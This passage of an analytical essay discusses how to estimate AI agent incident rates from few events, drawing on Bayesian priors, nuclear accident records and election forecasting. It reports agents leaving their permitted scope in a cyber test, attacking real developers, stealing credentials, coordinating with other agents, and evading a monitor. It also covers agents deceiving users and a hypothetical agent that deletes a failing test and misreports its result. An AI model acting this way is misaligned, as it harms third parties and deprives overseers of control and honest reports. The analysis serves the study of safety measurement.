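Both results follow from a general formula. After an event, the forecast rises by the variance of the possible rates divided by the old forecast. With two equally likely theories, the variance is the square of half the gap between them. The rise is 0.115² / 0.215, or about 6 points, in Alexander's example and 0.16² / 0.17, or about 15 points, in the altered one. So the size of the change depends on how unsure the person was about the rate. The pandemic's death toll does not affect the size of the change, although it matters for deciding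 how much to spend on preventing the next pandemic.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that COVID did not arrive in the first decade of observations, because the Russian flu of 1977 may also have come from a laboratory. This is a fair objection to the basis for Alexander's equal weights. But someone who began with equal weights in 1970, and then saw one leak and three decades without one, would have put 58% on the higher-risk theory by 2010, which is not far from Alexander's starting point of 50%.

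It is also uncertain whether COVID came from a lab leak. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it did should end up halfway between the two answers, at 23.7%. AI incidents usually involve less of this uncertainty, because a transcript can show what the agent did.

### The same estimate with more or less behind it

People usually consider more than two theories about a rate. They may think that anything from one serious incident per century to several per year is possible. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Someone with these beliefs reasons as if they had already seen a events in b years, so their estimate of the rate is a/b. After one event in a further t years, the estimate becomes (a + 1)/(b + t). The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

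Here are two people who both expect 0.1 incidents per year, or one per decade.

| | a | b (years) | Estimate before | After one year with one incident | After one year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Strong prior | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Before the incident, the two people would have given the same estimate of how likely it was. Afterwards, one should more than double that estimate and the other should barely change it. People who react very differently to the same incident may therefore both be reasoning correctly.

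This answers a common objection to Alexander's argument. Alexander wrote that the revelations about the film producer Harvey Weinstein should not have changed anyone's beliefs much, since Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was widespread. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that most people aren't insiders. Someone who had never thought about abuse in Hollywood, or about laboratory safety, had no existing model and could reasonably change their mind a lot. In the formula, the insider has a large b and the outsider a small one.

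The outsider can still look up the record, which is better than multiplying a vague guess by 2.5. Alexander points out that there have been well over a hundred mass shootings in the United States, so anyone who wants to know which political side commits more of them can count. One more case will hardly change the count, however much attention it gets. He also checked which fields have the most sexual harassment and found that people had it wrong, because they were going by scandals they had recently heard about. Retail has the most, and science and engineering are among the fields with the least.

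Insiders can make the opposite mistake and claim a larger b than they have. For example, an engineer's 20 years in computer security do not count as 20 years of experience with AI agents.

### A record with no events

Often the record contains no events, which doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without an event, the rule of three therefore gives 3/n as a reasonable upper limit for p, with 95% confidence.

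*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper limit on the rate of serious reactions is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could be 12 times as dangerous and still be consistent with this result. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

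For the same reason, a company that runs 1,000 safety tests without a failure can only say that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If customers then use the product a million times, 3,000 failures would be consistent with those tests. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and do not largely repeat one another.

One failure in n trials raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, a smaller change than people might expect.

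The rule misleads people who treat the limit it gives as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that regulators want companies to use the rule when a side effect that nobody saw in the trials appears after a drug has gone on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is.

Winkler and colleagues faced this problem personally when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives, and her parents needed to know whether she was ill or the test was wrong. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the false-positive rate was at the rule's upper limit, 3/13,000, the chance that Casey had it was under 2%. With a best estimate of 1 in 14,000, which used medical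 experts' knowledge of the test, the chance was about 5%. Using the supposedly cautious upper limit for errors therefore made a real illness look less likely.

Getting a best estimate from a record of zero events requires a prior, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is chosen. For the contrast agent, one standard "neutral" prior gives a risk of 0.6% and another gives 0.3%, while a prior that uses the old agent's record gives 0.02%. Winkler and colleagues prefer the last because, under the neutral priors, a risk above 50% is as likely as one below it, which no radiologist would believe about a contrast agent. An AI developer has a harder choice, since there may be no old product similar enough to use.

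### When one event should change a lot

Alexander's essay lists some cases in which people should learn from a single event. The clearest is an event that had seemed almost impossible. For example, if King Charles turned out to be a lizard from space, it would be sensible to wonder whether Joe Biden was one too.

Suppose someone gives 99% weight to the theory that a laboratory leak has a 1% chance per decade, and 1% weight to the theory that the chance is 33%. Their forecast is a 1.3% chance of a leak per decade. After one leak, the forecast rises to 9%, almost seven times as high, though they should still consider the first theory three times as likely as the second. Someone who gave the second theory no weight would still forecast 1% even after ten leaks.

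In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) compared the nuclear industry's predicted accident rates with the accidents that had happened, and found the short record sufficient to reject the predictions with very high confidence. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) report that an industry study put the risk of core damage in American reactors at about one in 50,000 reactor-years, while the world had seen ten core meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the expected number would have been 0.3.

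The comparison is a little unfair, because the industry study covers American reactors in about 2005, while most of the meltdowns happened before 1981, some in experimental reactors. From 1990 to 2011 there was one meltdown in roughly 9,500 reactor-years. Even if the predicted rate had held worldwide, the chance of at least one meltdown in that period would have been 17%. Raju reports that the conclusion holds under any reasonable assumption about how safety varied, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the early accidents are still relevant.

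An event can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had included in the model. People can disagree about whether an event did this, as they have over the September 11 attacks. Alexander suggests that someone who had charted the size of earlier terrorist attacks would have expected an enormous one every 50 years or so, and should have changed their estimate little when it came. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, arguing that groups like the IRA had used limited violence to support political demands, while the September 11 hijackers made no demands and tried to kill as many people as possible. On that view, the earlier attacks were a poor guide to the new kind.

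Alexander's own evidence is that attacks continued at about the same rate afterwards. Other commenters noted that governments had spent heavily on security in the meantime, so the rate might have risen without that spending. Passengers had also learned to fight hijackers instead of cooperating with them. People's reactions to an event can change the rate that the event is being used to estimate.

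Sometimes an event shows that people have been counting badly. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined a shop that checks its stock every evening and finds about $200 worth missing. Then the owner learns that a thief took $500 worth that the check missed. It is only one theft, but the owner no longer knows how much is being stolen. Similarly, if an AI agent breaks into a system and the company's monitoring misses it, the company should worry about all the earlier runs in which the monitoring found nothing.

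The ordinary formula also covers another of Alexander's exceptions well enough, that of a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity, though he describes this as learning how the world works rather than drawing from a distribution. Most people believe that a spouse is either very unlikely to cheat or quite likely to, with little in between. Those two theories predict such different chances of cheating that one event changes the forecast a lot. Beliefs about a new AI model may be split in the same way. If a model either has a tendency to deceive its users or doesn't, we can learn a lot about that model from one clear case of deception.

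### Precedents also change which cases seem relevant

Bet On It's *Against Recent Events* goes much further than Alexander, arguing that recent events are almost never good enough evidence to show anything and that serious thinkers should consider the whole of human history instead. This is reasonable advice about war or demagogues, which have thousands of years of history, but it doesn't help much with capable AI agents, because nearly everything they have done is recent. Someone who wants a longer record has to decide which older cases, such as earlier chatbots, ordinary software failures or dishonest employees, are similar enough to include.

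Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, argue that a single event can change which past cases people judge relevant. One of their examples is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Uprisings had failed in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989, after the Soviet Union had adopted the more open policy of glasnost, Poland broke free. Its success raised the overall success rate from 0 in 2 to 1 in 3, which was still discouraging. But it also suggested that glasnost had made the earlier attempts irrelevant, and the success rate since glasnost was 1 in 1.

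A precedent can also lead people to stop using a feature to predict outcomes. Before 2008, no Black candidate had been elected president of the United States, and many people thought none could be. Barack Obama's victory changed the proportion of Black presidents since the Second World War from 0 in 11 to 1 in 12. Argenziano and Gilboa think it affected beliefs much more than one would expect from that change, because people stopped using race to predict who could win.

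In this model, people estimate a probability from past cases that share the relevant features. They choose the features that would have best predicted past outcomes. To test a set of features, they predict each case's outcome from the other cases and add up the squared errors. A feature counts as relevant if using it reduces the total.

In an invented example, a laboratory has tested ten AI agents, and three of them left their permitted scope. It then tests an eleventh, the first that keeps memories between tasks, and that agent also leaves its scope. If the laboratory ignores memory, the squared errors add up to 3.08. If it treats the agent with memory as a separate class, they add up to 2.84 (the model predicts 50% for a case with nothing to compare it to). Because the second total is lower, memory now counts as relevant, and the model predicts a 100% chance that the next agent with memory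 will leave its scope. If the eleventh agent had stayed within its scope, the totals would have been 2.64 without the feature and 2.84 with it, and the laboratory would have ignored memory.

This illustrates a general result in the model, that a new feature becomes relevant only if the case that introduces it has the less common outcome. Argenziano and Gilboa compare it to seeing a green horse for the first time. People will remember the colour if the horse is unusually fast, but will put it down to chance if the horse runs like most others.

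The model also explains why early events influence a reputation so much. Suppose university deans have usually failed to enforce the rules. A new dean who enforces them in her first case sets herself apart from her predecessors. If she lets that case go, she will need to enforce the rules at least three times before her name counts as a relevant feature. An AI company whose first agent causes a scandal may have a similar problem with its second.

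This is convincing as a description of how people react, but much less so as advice, because it invites overfitting. The eleventh agent was probably the first in several other respects too, and the procedure would pick out each of them for the same reason. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) prove something close to this in *Second-order induction in prediction problems*. When there are many features and few cases, there is usually no single best way to judge similarity, so reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree about which cases matter. In Poland, people had a good reason from outside the data to think that glasnost mattered, because the Soviet government had changed the policy that crushed the earlier uprisings. Someone who says that an incident marks a new era for AI also needs a good reason from outside the data.

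### Rates that change

The gamma formula assumes a constant rate, which is fine for a coin or a roulette wheel, but engineers keep changing reactors and AI systems. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the effect of the 2011 Fukushima accident on the risk of a core meltdown under different assumptions about change. With 433 reactors running, their rates imply the following chances of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the next year.

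| Assumption | Chance before Fukushima | Chance after | Effect on the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has never changed | 23% | 25% | up 8% |
| The rate falls steadily over time | 0.4% | 1.4% | more than 3 times as high |
| The rate drifts, so old data count for less | 1.9% | 57% | 44 times as high |

All three rows use the same accidents. How much Fukushima should change our estimate of risk ranges from hardly at all to enormously, depending almost entirely on what we assume about the older reactors.

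The constant rate fits the record badly. It implies about six meltdowns between 1990 and 2011, when only one occurred. A steadily falling rate implies 1.3, which is much closer, although Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted that rate to the same accidents.

The estimate rose by a factor of 44 (the paper's abstract says ten, but the results give 44) because the model heavily discounts old data. The weight of all earlier data shrinks by about 19% every year, so after 22 years an accident has about 1% of its original weight. The last meltdown before Fukushima was in 1989, so by 2010 past accidents had almost no weight in the model, and adding one had a huge effect. A 57% chance of another meltdown within a year is hard to believe when there had been one in two decades. But Escobar Rangel and Lévêque make a good case that the true effect was larger than 8%. Researchers had known since the 1980s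 that waves over 10 metres high had struck that coast, but neither the operator nor the regulator had acted on it, and other plants might have the same weakness.

Nuclear reactors run for decades, so most of next year's reactors are the same as this year's. AI developers replace their main models every few months, and each new model may behave differently in ways that nobody intended. This turnover weakens a prior based on earlier models. The person with the strong prior has in effect seen 5 incidents in 50 years. If a new generation of models makes nine-tenths of that experience irrelevant, half an incident in 5 years remains, which is the weak prior in the earlier table. The estimate is still 0.1 per year, but one incident will now raise it to 0.25 instead of 0.12.

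When models are replaced often, the lesson from an incident also becomes outdated sooner. Suppose each new model halves the relevance of earlier evidence, and there are three new models a year. An incident that counts as one event today will count as an eighth of an event a year from now. So with fast-changing systems, people should react more strongly to a new incident and also be readier to drop the conclusion later. In practice, they often dismiss the first incident as a fluke and then repeat its lesson for years.

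Using an old model's record as the starting point for judging a new one can be too optimistic, even if the new model is at least as safe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the new software is certain to be more reliable. In an invented example, an old program has a 50% chance of being bad and failing once in 100 runs, and a 50% chance of being good and failing once in a million. The new version is the same except that, if it is bad, it fails only once in 1,000 runs. It then completes 500 test runs without failing.

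The new version would often pass those 500 runs even if it were bad, so the correct estimate of its failure rate is about 1 in 2,600. This is nearly six times as high as the estimate of 1 in 15,000 obtained by using the old program's record as the prior, under which the runs almost rule out the bad case. The improvement made the fault rarer and therefore harder to find by testing. AI developers who fix the most frequent misbehaviour in each model may face the same difficulty.

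It is also unclear whether the rate for AI is going up or down. Reactors had a long record of improvement. A new AI model may misbehave less often than the last one but be capable of doing more damage when it does. If the chance of an incident per run falls by half while the number of runs grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents.

Some parts of an AI system change much more slowly than the model. In Anthropic's three incidents, a test environment that should have been closed had a live internet connection. A lesson about how Mythos 5 reasons may not apply to its successor, but a company that doesn't check its network settings will have the same problem with the next model.

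## How many independent observations an incident contains

To update an estimate of a rate, an analyst has to decide how many events they have seen, which is often unclear with AI agents. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages with one another. An analyst could count them as 1,200 observations or as one, but for most purposes the right number is much closer to one. The reasoning is easiest to see in elections, where fifty states vote on the same day.

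### Fifty states and one election

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many presidential elections must pass before a skilled forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more of them correctly than someone who picks each winner by tossing a coin.

| Forecaster is right | Elections needed | Years |
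|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which correctly predicted three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020. After one election, such a forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the coin-tosser, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of elections, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. An advantage one-fifth as large therefore takes roughly 25 times as many elections to show.

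These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. Suppose the favourite really has an 89% chance of winning every time. Someone who always forecasts 89% would need 2,588 years to build a reliably better record than someone who always forecasts 85%.

Forecasters also predict the result in every state, so four elections might seem to provide 200 tests instead of four. Grimmer and colleagues show why they don't. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, and σ² is the variance of a single call, which is either right or wrong. Let r be the correlation between any two calls in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

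σ²(1 − r)/(N × T) + σ²r/T

Adding states shrinks the first term, but only more elections can shrink the second, because it doesn't contain N. Polling errors are correlated across states. For example, if polls miss some of Trump's voters in Wisconsin, they probably miss them in Michigan too.

Counting states has two further problems. Most states are so easy to call that a correct forecast shows almost no skill. And the national winner depends on a few large, close states, so a forecaster can predict the average state better than a rival and still be worse at predicting who becomes president.

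State results help somewhat. In a simulation, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and asked how many elections it would take to distinguish its record from its rivals'. When they scored only the error in electoral votes, telling it apart from The Economist's forecast took more than 1,000 elections. Scoring the probabilities given for each state cut that to 21, which is still 84 years of elections.

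A forecaster could reply that, besides its track record, we can judge a forecast by whether it uses sensible predictors and sound statistics, whether other people can reproduce it, and how early it came out. Grimmer and colleagues accept this, but think these criteria mainly rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals" and can't settle arguments between serious forecasters.

This seems a little too pessimistic. In 2020 the statistician Andrew Gelman noticed that in FiveThirtyEight's simulated election results, Trump tended to do worse in Mississippi when he did better in Washington state. That was almost certainly a fault in the model, and Gelman found it before any votes were counted.

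Forecasts of vote share also give more information than a choice of winner, although here they don't settle the main dispute. From 2008 to 2020, poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote share by 0.9 points on average, while the average of the forecasts based on the economy and the president's record missed it by 1.0.

### Counting 1,200 agents

An AI incident is like a single election with many states. With T = 1, the variance formula becomes

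σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N

If the observations were independent, n of them would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

This is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the N correlated ones. It equals N when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1, however large N is. In the furniture shop, the agent's 80 refunds of 50 euros all came from one decision to split a single refund, so they are not 80 independent failures.

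| Correlation r | 50 states | 1,200 agents | 12,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 92 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As the number of agents grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents. When r is 0.1, a group of 1,200 agents provides about as much information as 10 independent observations, and another 10,800 agents would add almost nothing.

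These values of r are only illustrations. Suppose that agents break the rules 20% of the time, averaged over every situation they might meet. If we learn that one agent in an event broke them, the chance that another agent in the same event did too rises to 28% if r is 0.1, and to 60% if r is 0.5. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a model and a task and could read each other's messages, so a high value of r is plausible.

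The 1,200 agents alone aren't enough to estimate r. That requires several events, because r measures how much more alike agents are within one event than across events. The formula also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, which is unlikely if a few early messages influenced every agent that read them later.

Suppose 60% of 1,200 agents did something forbidden. If the agents acted independently, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 57% to 63%. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, it would be about 31% to 83%. The correlation doesn't change the fact that 60% of the agents in this event did it, but it matters when someone uses the event to predict the next one.

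### What the runs in the British test estimate

The same distinction applies to AISI's security test of July 2026. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. AISI's overall rate was lower because it included six other models.

| Model | Runs | Runs that left the permitted scope | Rate |
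|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% average depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If each model had kept its own incident rate but all had the same number of runs, the overall rate would have been about 3%. The zero in the third row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those five models averaged only about nine runs each, and a model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

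The interval for Mythos 5 assumes that the 43 runs were independent, and they weren't quite. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. If this produced a correlation of just 0.1 between runs, the 43 runs would give only about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 5% to 55%. AISI noted that the 19 out-of-scope actions it had catalogued were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity.

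Even the wider interval covers only this setup, in which the agents faced a hard challenge with live internet access and no filters against misuse. OpenAI notes that although the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named some systems that were not, it didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. A different prompt might have produced a different rate. Running Mythos 5 another 1,000 times on the same challenge would make the 21% estimate very precise but provide almost no information about other challenges, just as results from more states can't replace results from more elections.

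Finding out how models behave in other setups requires testing them there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up, in which eight models attempted cybersecurity challenges in 100 different simulated scenarios. Anthropic built its own simulated challenge, in which the only way to find the flag was to leave the permitted scope.

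| Setup | What counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test, on the real internet | Any action beyond the scope | 21% | not tested |
| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's simulated challenge | A severely harmful action | about 80% | about 30% |

The rates for Mythos 5.1, a later model, differ by a factor of about 100 between the two simulations. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tests counted different actions and Anthropic warns that it is unsure about its own setup. But anyone who had seen only one figure would have badly misjudged the other. Mythos 5 did much worse than Mythos 5.1 in both simulations, and that comparison is more reliable than any of the rates.

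Differences between models were large in AISI's simulations too. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so some of them might behave worse outside a test.

For predicting what will happen in a new setup, one run in each of 100 scenarios is much better than 100 runs in one scenario. But these scenarios are worth fewer than 100 independent observations, because an automated process generated them all, and all are cybersecurity challenges that begin with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far the results apply to other kinds of work. An office that uses Mythos 5 to reconcile invoices can't treat any of the percentages in the table as its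 own risk.

### Which incidents come to light

The calculations so far assume that every incident is known. But an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and decides to publish it.

In the British test, AISI's security team noticed on July 28 that data was leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The out-of-scope actions had begun on July 25. AISI had not built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer if the agent hadn't used Tor. Once the team knew what to look for, it reviewed all 122 runs and found the other cases, then reviewed about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

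Anthropic's incidents came to light even more indirectly. The company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it initially reached had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, all three incidents might still be unknown.

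That first search covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude, the company's AI model, reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

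This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens more such incidents, but weaker evidence that they contain none. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the team already knew about these four when it ran the search. The search is most likely to miss incidents in which the model's written reasoning makes the attack look harmless. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

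The larger search also shows that a denominator can easily mislead. The four incidents involved seven runs. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than the rate from the first search. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, not because the models behaved better. In most of these, the model had no instruction to attack anything and no way to reach the internet. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both an instruction to attack something and a way to reach the internet.

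Disclosures also prompt one another. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cited four recent cases, all of which had become public between July 21 and August 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each published their own, and the fourth, at Meta, came from a press report. Charting incidents by disclosure date makes the summer of 2026 look like a sudden outbreak, even though the events in Anthropic's cases alone go back to January.

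Companies that search hard for incidents and publish the results will appear to have more of them than companies that don't. Anthropic's four incidents partly reflect its willingness to look. A company that never searched could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents.

### Lists of incidents

The best-known list of agent misbehaviour is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 entries so far. In each, an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores the entries for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to hide this), and found both in 25 of them.

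We can't infer from these incidents that 57% of misbehaving agents both overreach and deceive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the incidents came from public documents such as the safety reports companies publish with new models, from private reports by companies, and from cheating in METR's own tests. Each source captures a different selection of incidents. Companies may be more likely to write up a dramatic case than a dull one, which would raise the share with deception. But agents that deceive successfully don't get caught, which would lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

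METR also depended on the companies' cooperation. It first collected the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and private information. Under the agreement, a company could withdraw silently and remove private information about itself. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. So readers can't use the list to tell which company's agents behave worst.

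METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to seem to have done so. The 44 collected cases can't by themselves show how often this happens, but METR's own tests can, at least for those tasks, because METR knows how many times it ran them. The collected cases are better evidence that certain things can happen at all. For example, one well-documented case is enough to show that a deployed agent can hide evidence of what it did.

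Selection affects public databases even more. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which groups all reports about one event under a single entry. On its *AI agent systems* page, one entry has 34 reports about a spying campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent. Grouping them is right because 34 articles about one campaign are still one observation of it, and the number of articles reflects how much the campaign interested journalists. But grouping can't correct for incidents that are missing because nobody wrote about them.

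### Why a rising count may not mean a rising rate

The number of public incidents is the number of runs, times the rate of incidents per run, times the share of incidents that became public. In the example below, as in the earlier one of a safer but busier model, the number of runs grows tenfold while the risk per run halves, but here a larger share of incidents also becomes public.

| | First year | Second year |
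|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents | 10 | 50 |
| Share that become public | 20% | 40% |
| Public incidents | 2 | 20 |

A newspaper could accurately report that incidents had risen tenfold even though each run had become half as risky. The count may also fall while agents become more dangerous, if companies stop publishing incident reports.

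The number of incidents sometimes matters more than the rate. A larger number of runs doesn't make the people harmed in the second year any better off, and an emergency service should plan for 50 incidents. But someone who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one needs the rate.

Incident rates can also look different depending on whether they are measured per run or per hour. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If agents used to work for one hour at a time and now work for 20, the rate per run could rise a lot while the rate per hour stayed the same. Incidents per run would be the better measure for deciding whether to start a 20-hour job, and incidents per hour would be better for comparing how two models behave.

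### What reporting duties would add

Laws can make the record of incidents depend less on journalists and companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

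Both laws define incidents mainly by severe harm. The EU's definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. California's covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. AISI's most serious case would probably fall outside both, because the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer, and the stranger refused the code. The PyPI case is harder to classify, because the model stole a real company's credentials. So the laws should improve records of disasters more than records of near misses, which are more common and often just as informative about the model.

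Much of what developers report will also stay confidential. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. A summary could give the number of reported incidents under a fixed definition, which would be better than counting headlines.

A deadline that starts when an incident is discovered doesn't require anyone to look for incidents. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, and only because it was gathering files for someone else. Neither law requires developers to say how many comparable runs they had or how many they searched. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to record which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Those details would show which runs belong in the denominator, but the developer would still have to count them.

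## Getting more evidence out of a single case

An airline that has had one crash can't wait for 20 more before it draws conclusions. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations can learn from so few events. They suggested getting more out of each one, and also learning from events that almost happened, which are the "or fewer" in the title.

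An organisation can learn more from a single event by observing more aspects of it. A battle has one result, but an army can also learn from the orders that went missing, the supplies that arrived late and the units that did better than expected. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022), which applies these ideas to aviation, treats an accident as a collection of smaller events and looks for the connections between them. AI transcripts suit this approach well because an investigator can examine each step. In the AISI test, for example, the agent had to invent people, set up accounts for them and write to the maintainer.

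People can also interpret one event in several ways. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence both that the danger was real and that the safeguards worked. March and colleagues wanted organisations to consider both readings instead of choosing one straight away.

Finally, organisations can study what did not happen. A near-history is something that almost happened, such as a collision between two aircraft that passed 100 metres apart. Organisations can also construct a hypothetical history by changing the conditions, for example by putting the same two flights in fog. In the AISI case, the obvious near-history is that the maintainer was busy that day and approved the code.

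March and colleagues didn't promise that these methods would work. In their terms, learning is reliable if people in the organisation come to share a stable interpretation, and valid if the interpretation helps them to predict and control events. These aims can conflict. Collecting more interpretations makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also makes agreement harder, and a company that needs to agree quickly may settle on a false interpretation. Imagined histories have another weakness, because people build them from the beliefs they are trying to test. A developer who thinks that agents misbehave only when prompts are vague will tend to imagine incidents with vague prompts.

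Nor does closer study add to the number of incidents. It can help to explain one run but says almost nothing about the rate.

### Looking for clues

Process tracing means searching a single case for evidence of how its outcome came about. Political scientists use it to study wars and revolutions, drawing on meeting minutes, letters and the order in which people acted. The sociologist Charles Ragin argues in course slides from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods that causal processes are easiest to see within a single case, whereas a correlation across many cases may be spurious.

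A clue favours an explanation if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on the explanation are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of clue. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive. For example, whoever committed a murder in Leeds was probably in Leeds that day. Many other people were there too, so passing the test proves little about a suspect, but failing it almost rules them out. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation. Finding the suspect standing over the body with the gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers leave before they are found, so not finding this is only weak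 evidence of innocence.

Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a program until all 200 of its automated tests pass. The agent deletes one failing test and reports success. It may have mistaken the test for an obsolete one, or it may have been cheating to get a passing result. At first, the engineers think the two explanations are equally likely.

An agent that honestly thought the test was obsolete would almost certainly have opened the project's list of retired tests. A cheating agent might have opened it too, because agents read a lot of files. The engineers also check whether the agent edited its report to still show 200 tests. Few cheating agents would do this, but an agent making an honest mistake would have very little reason to.

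| Clue | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio if they find it | Ratio if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the list (hoop test for honest mistake) | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Edited the report (smoking-gun test for cheating) | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |

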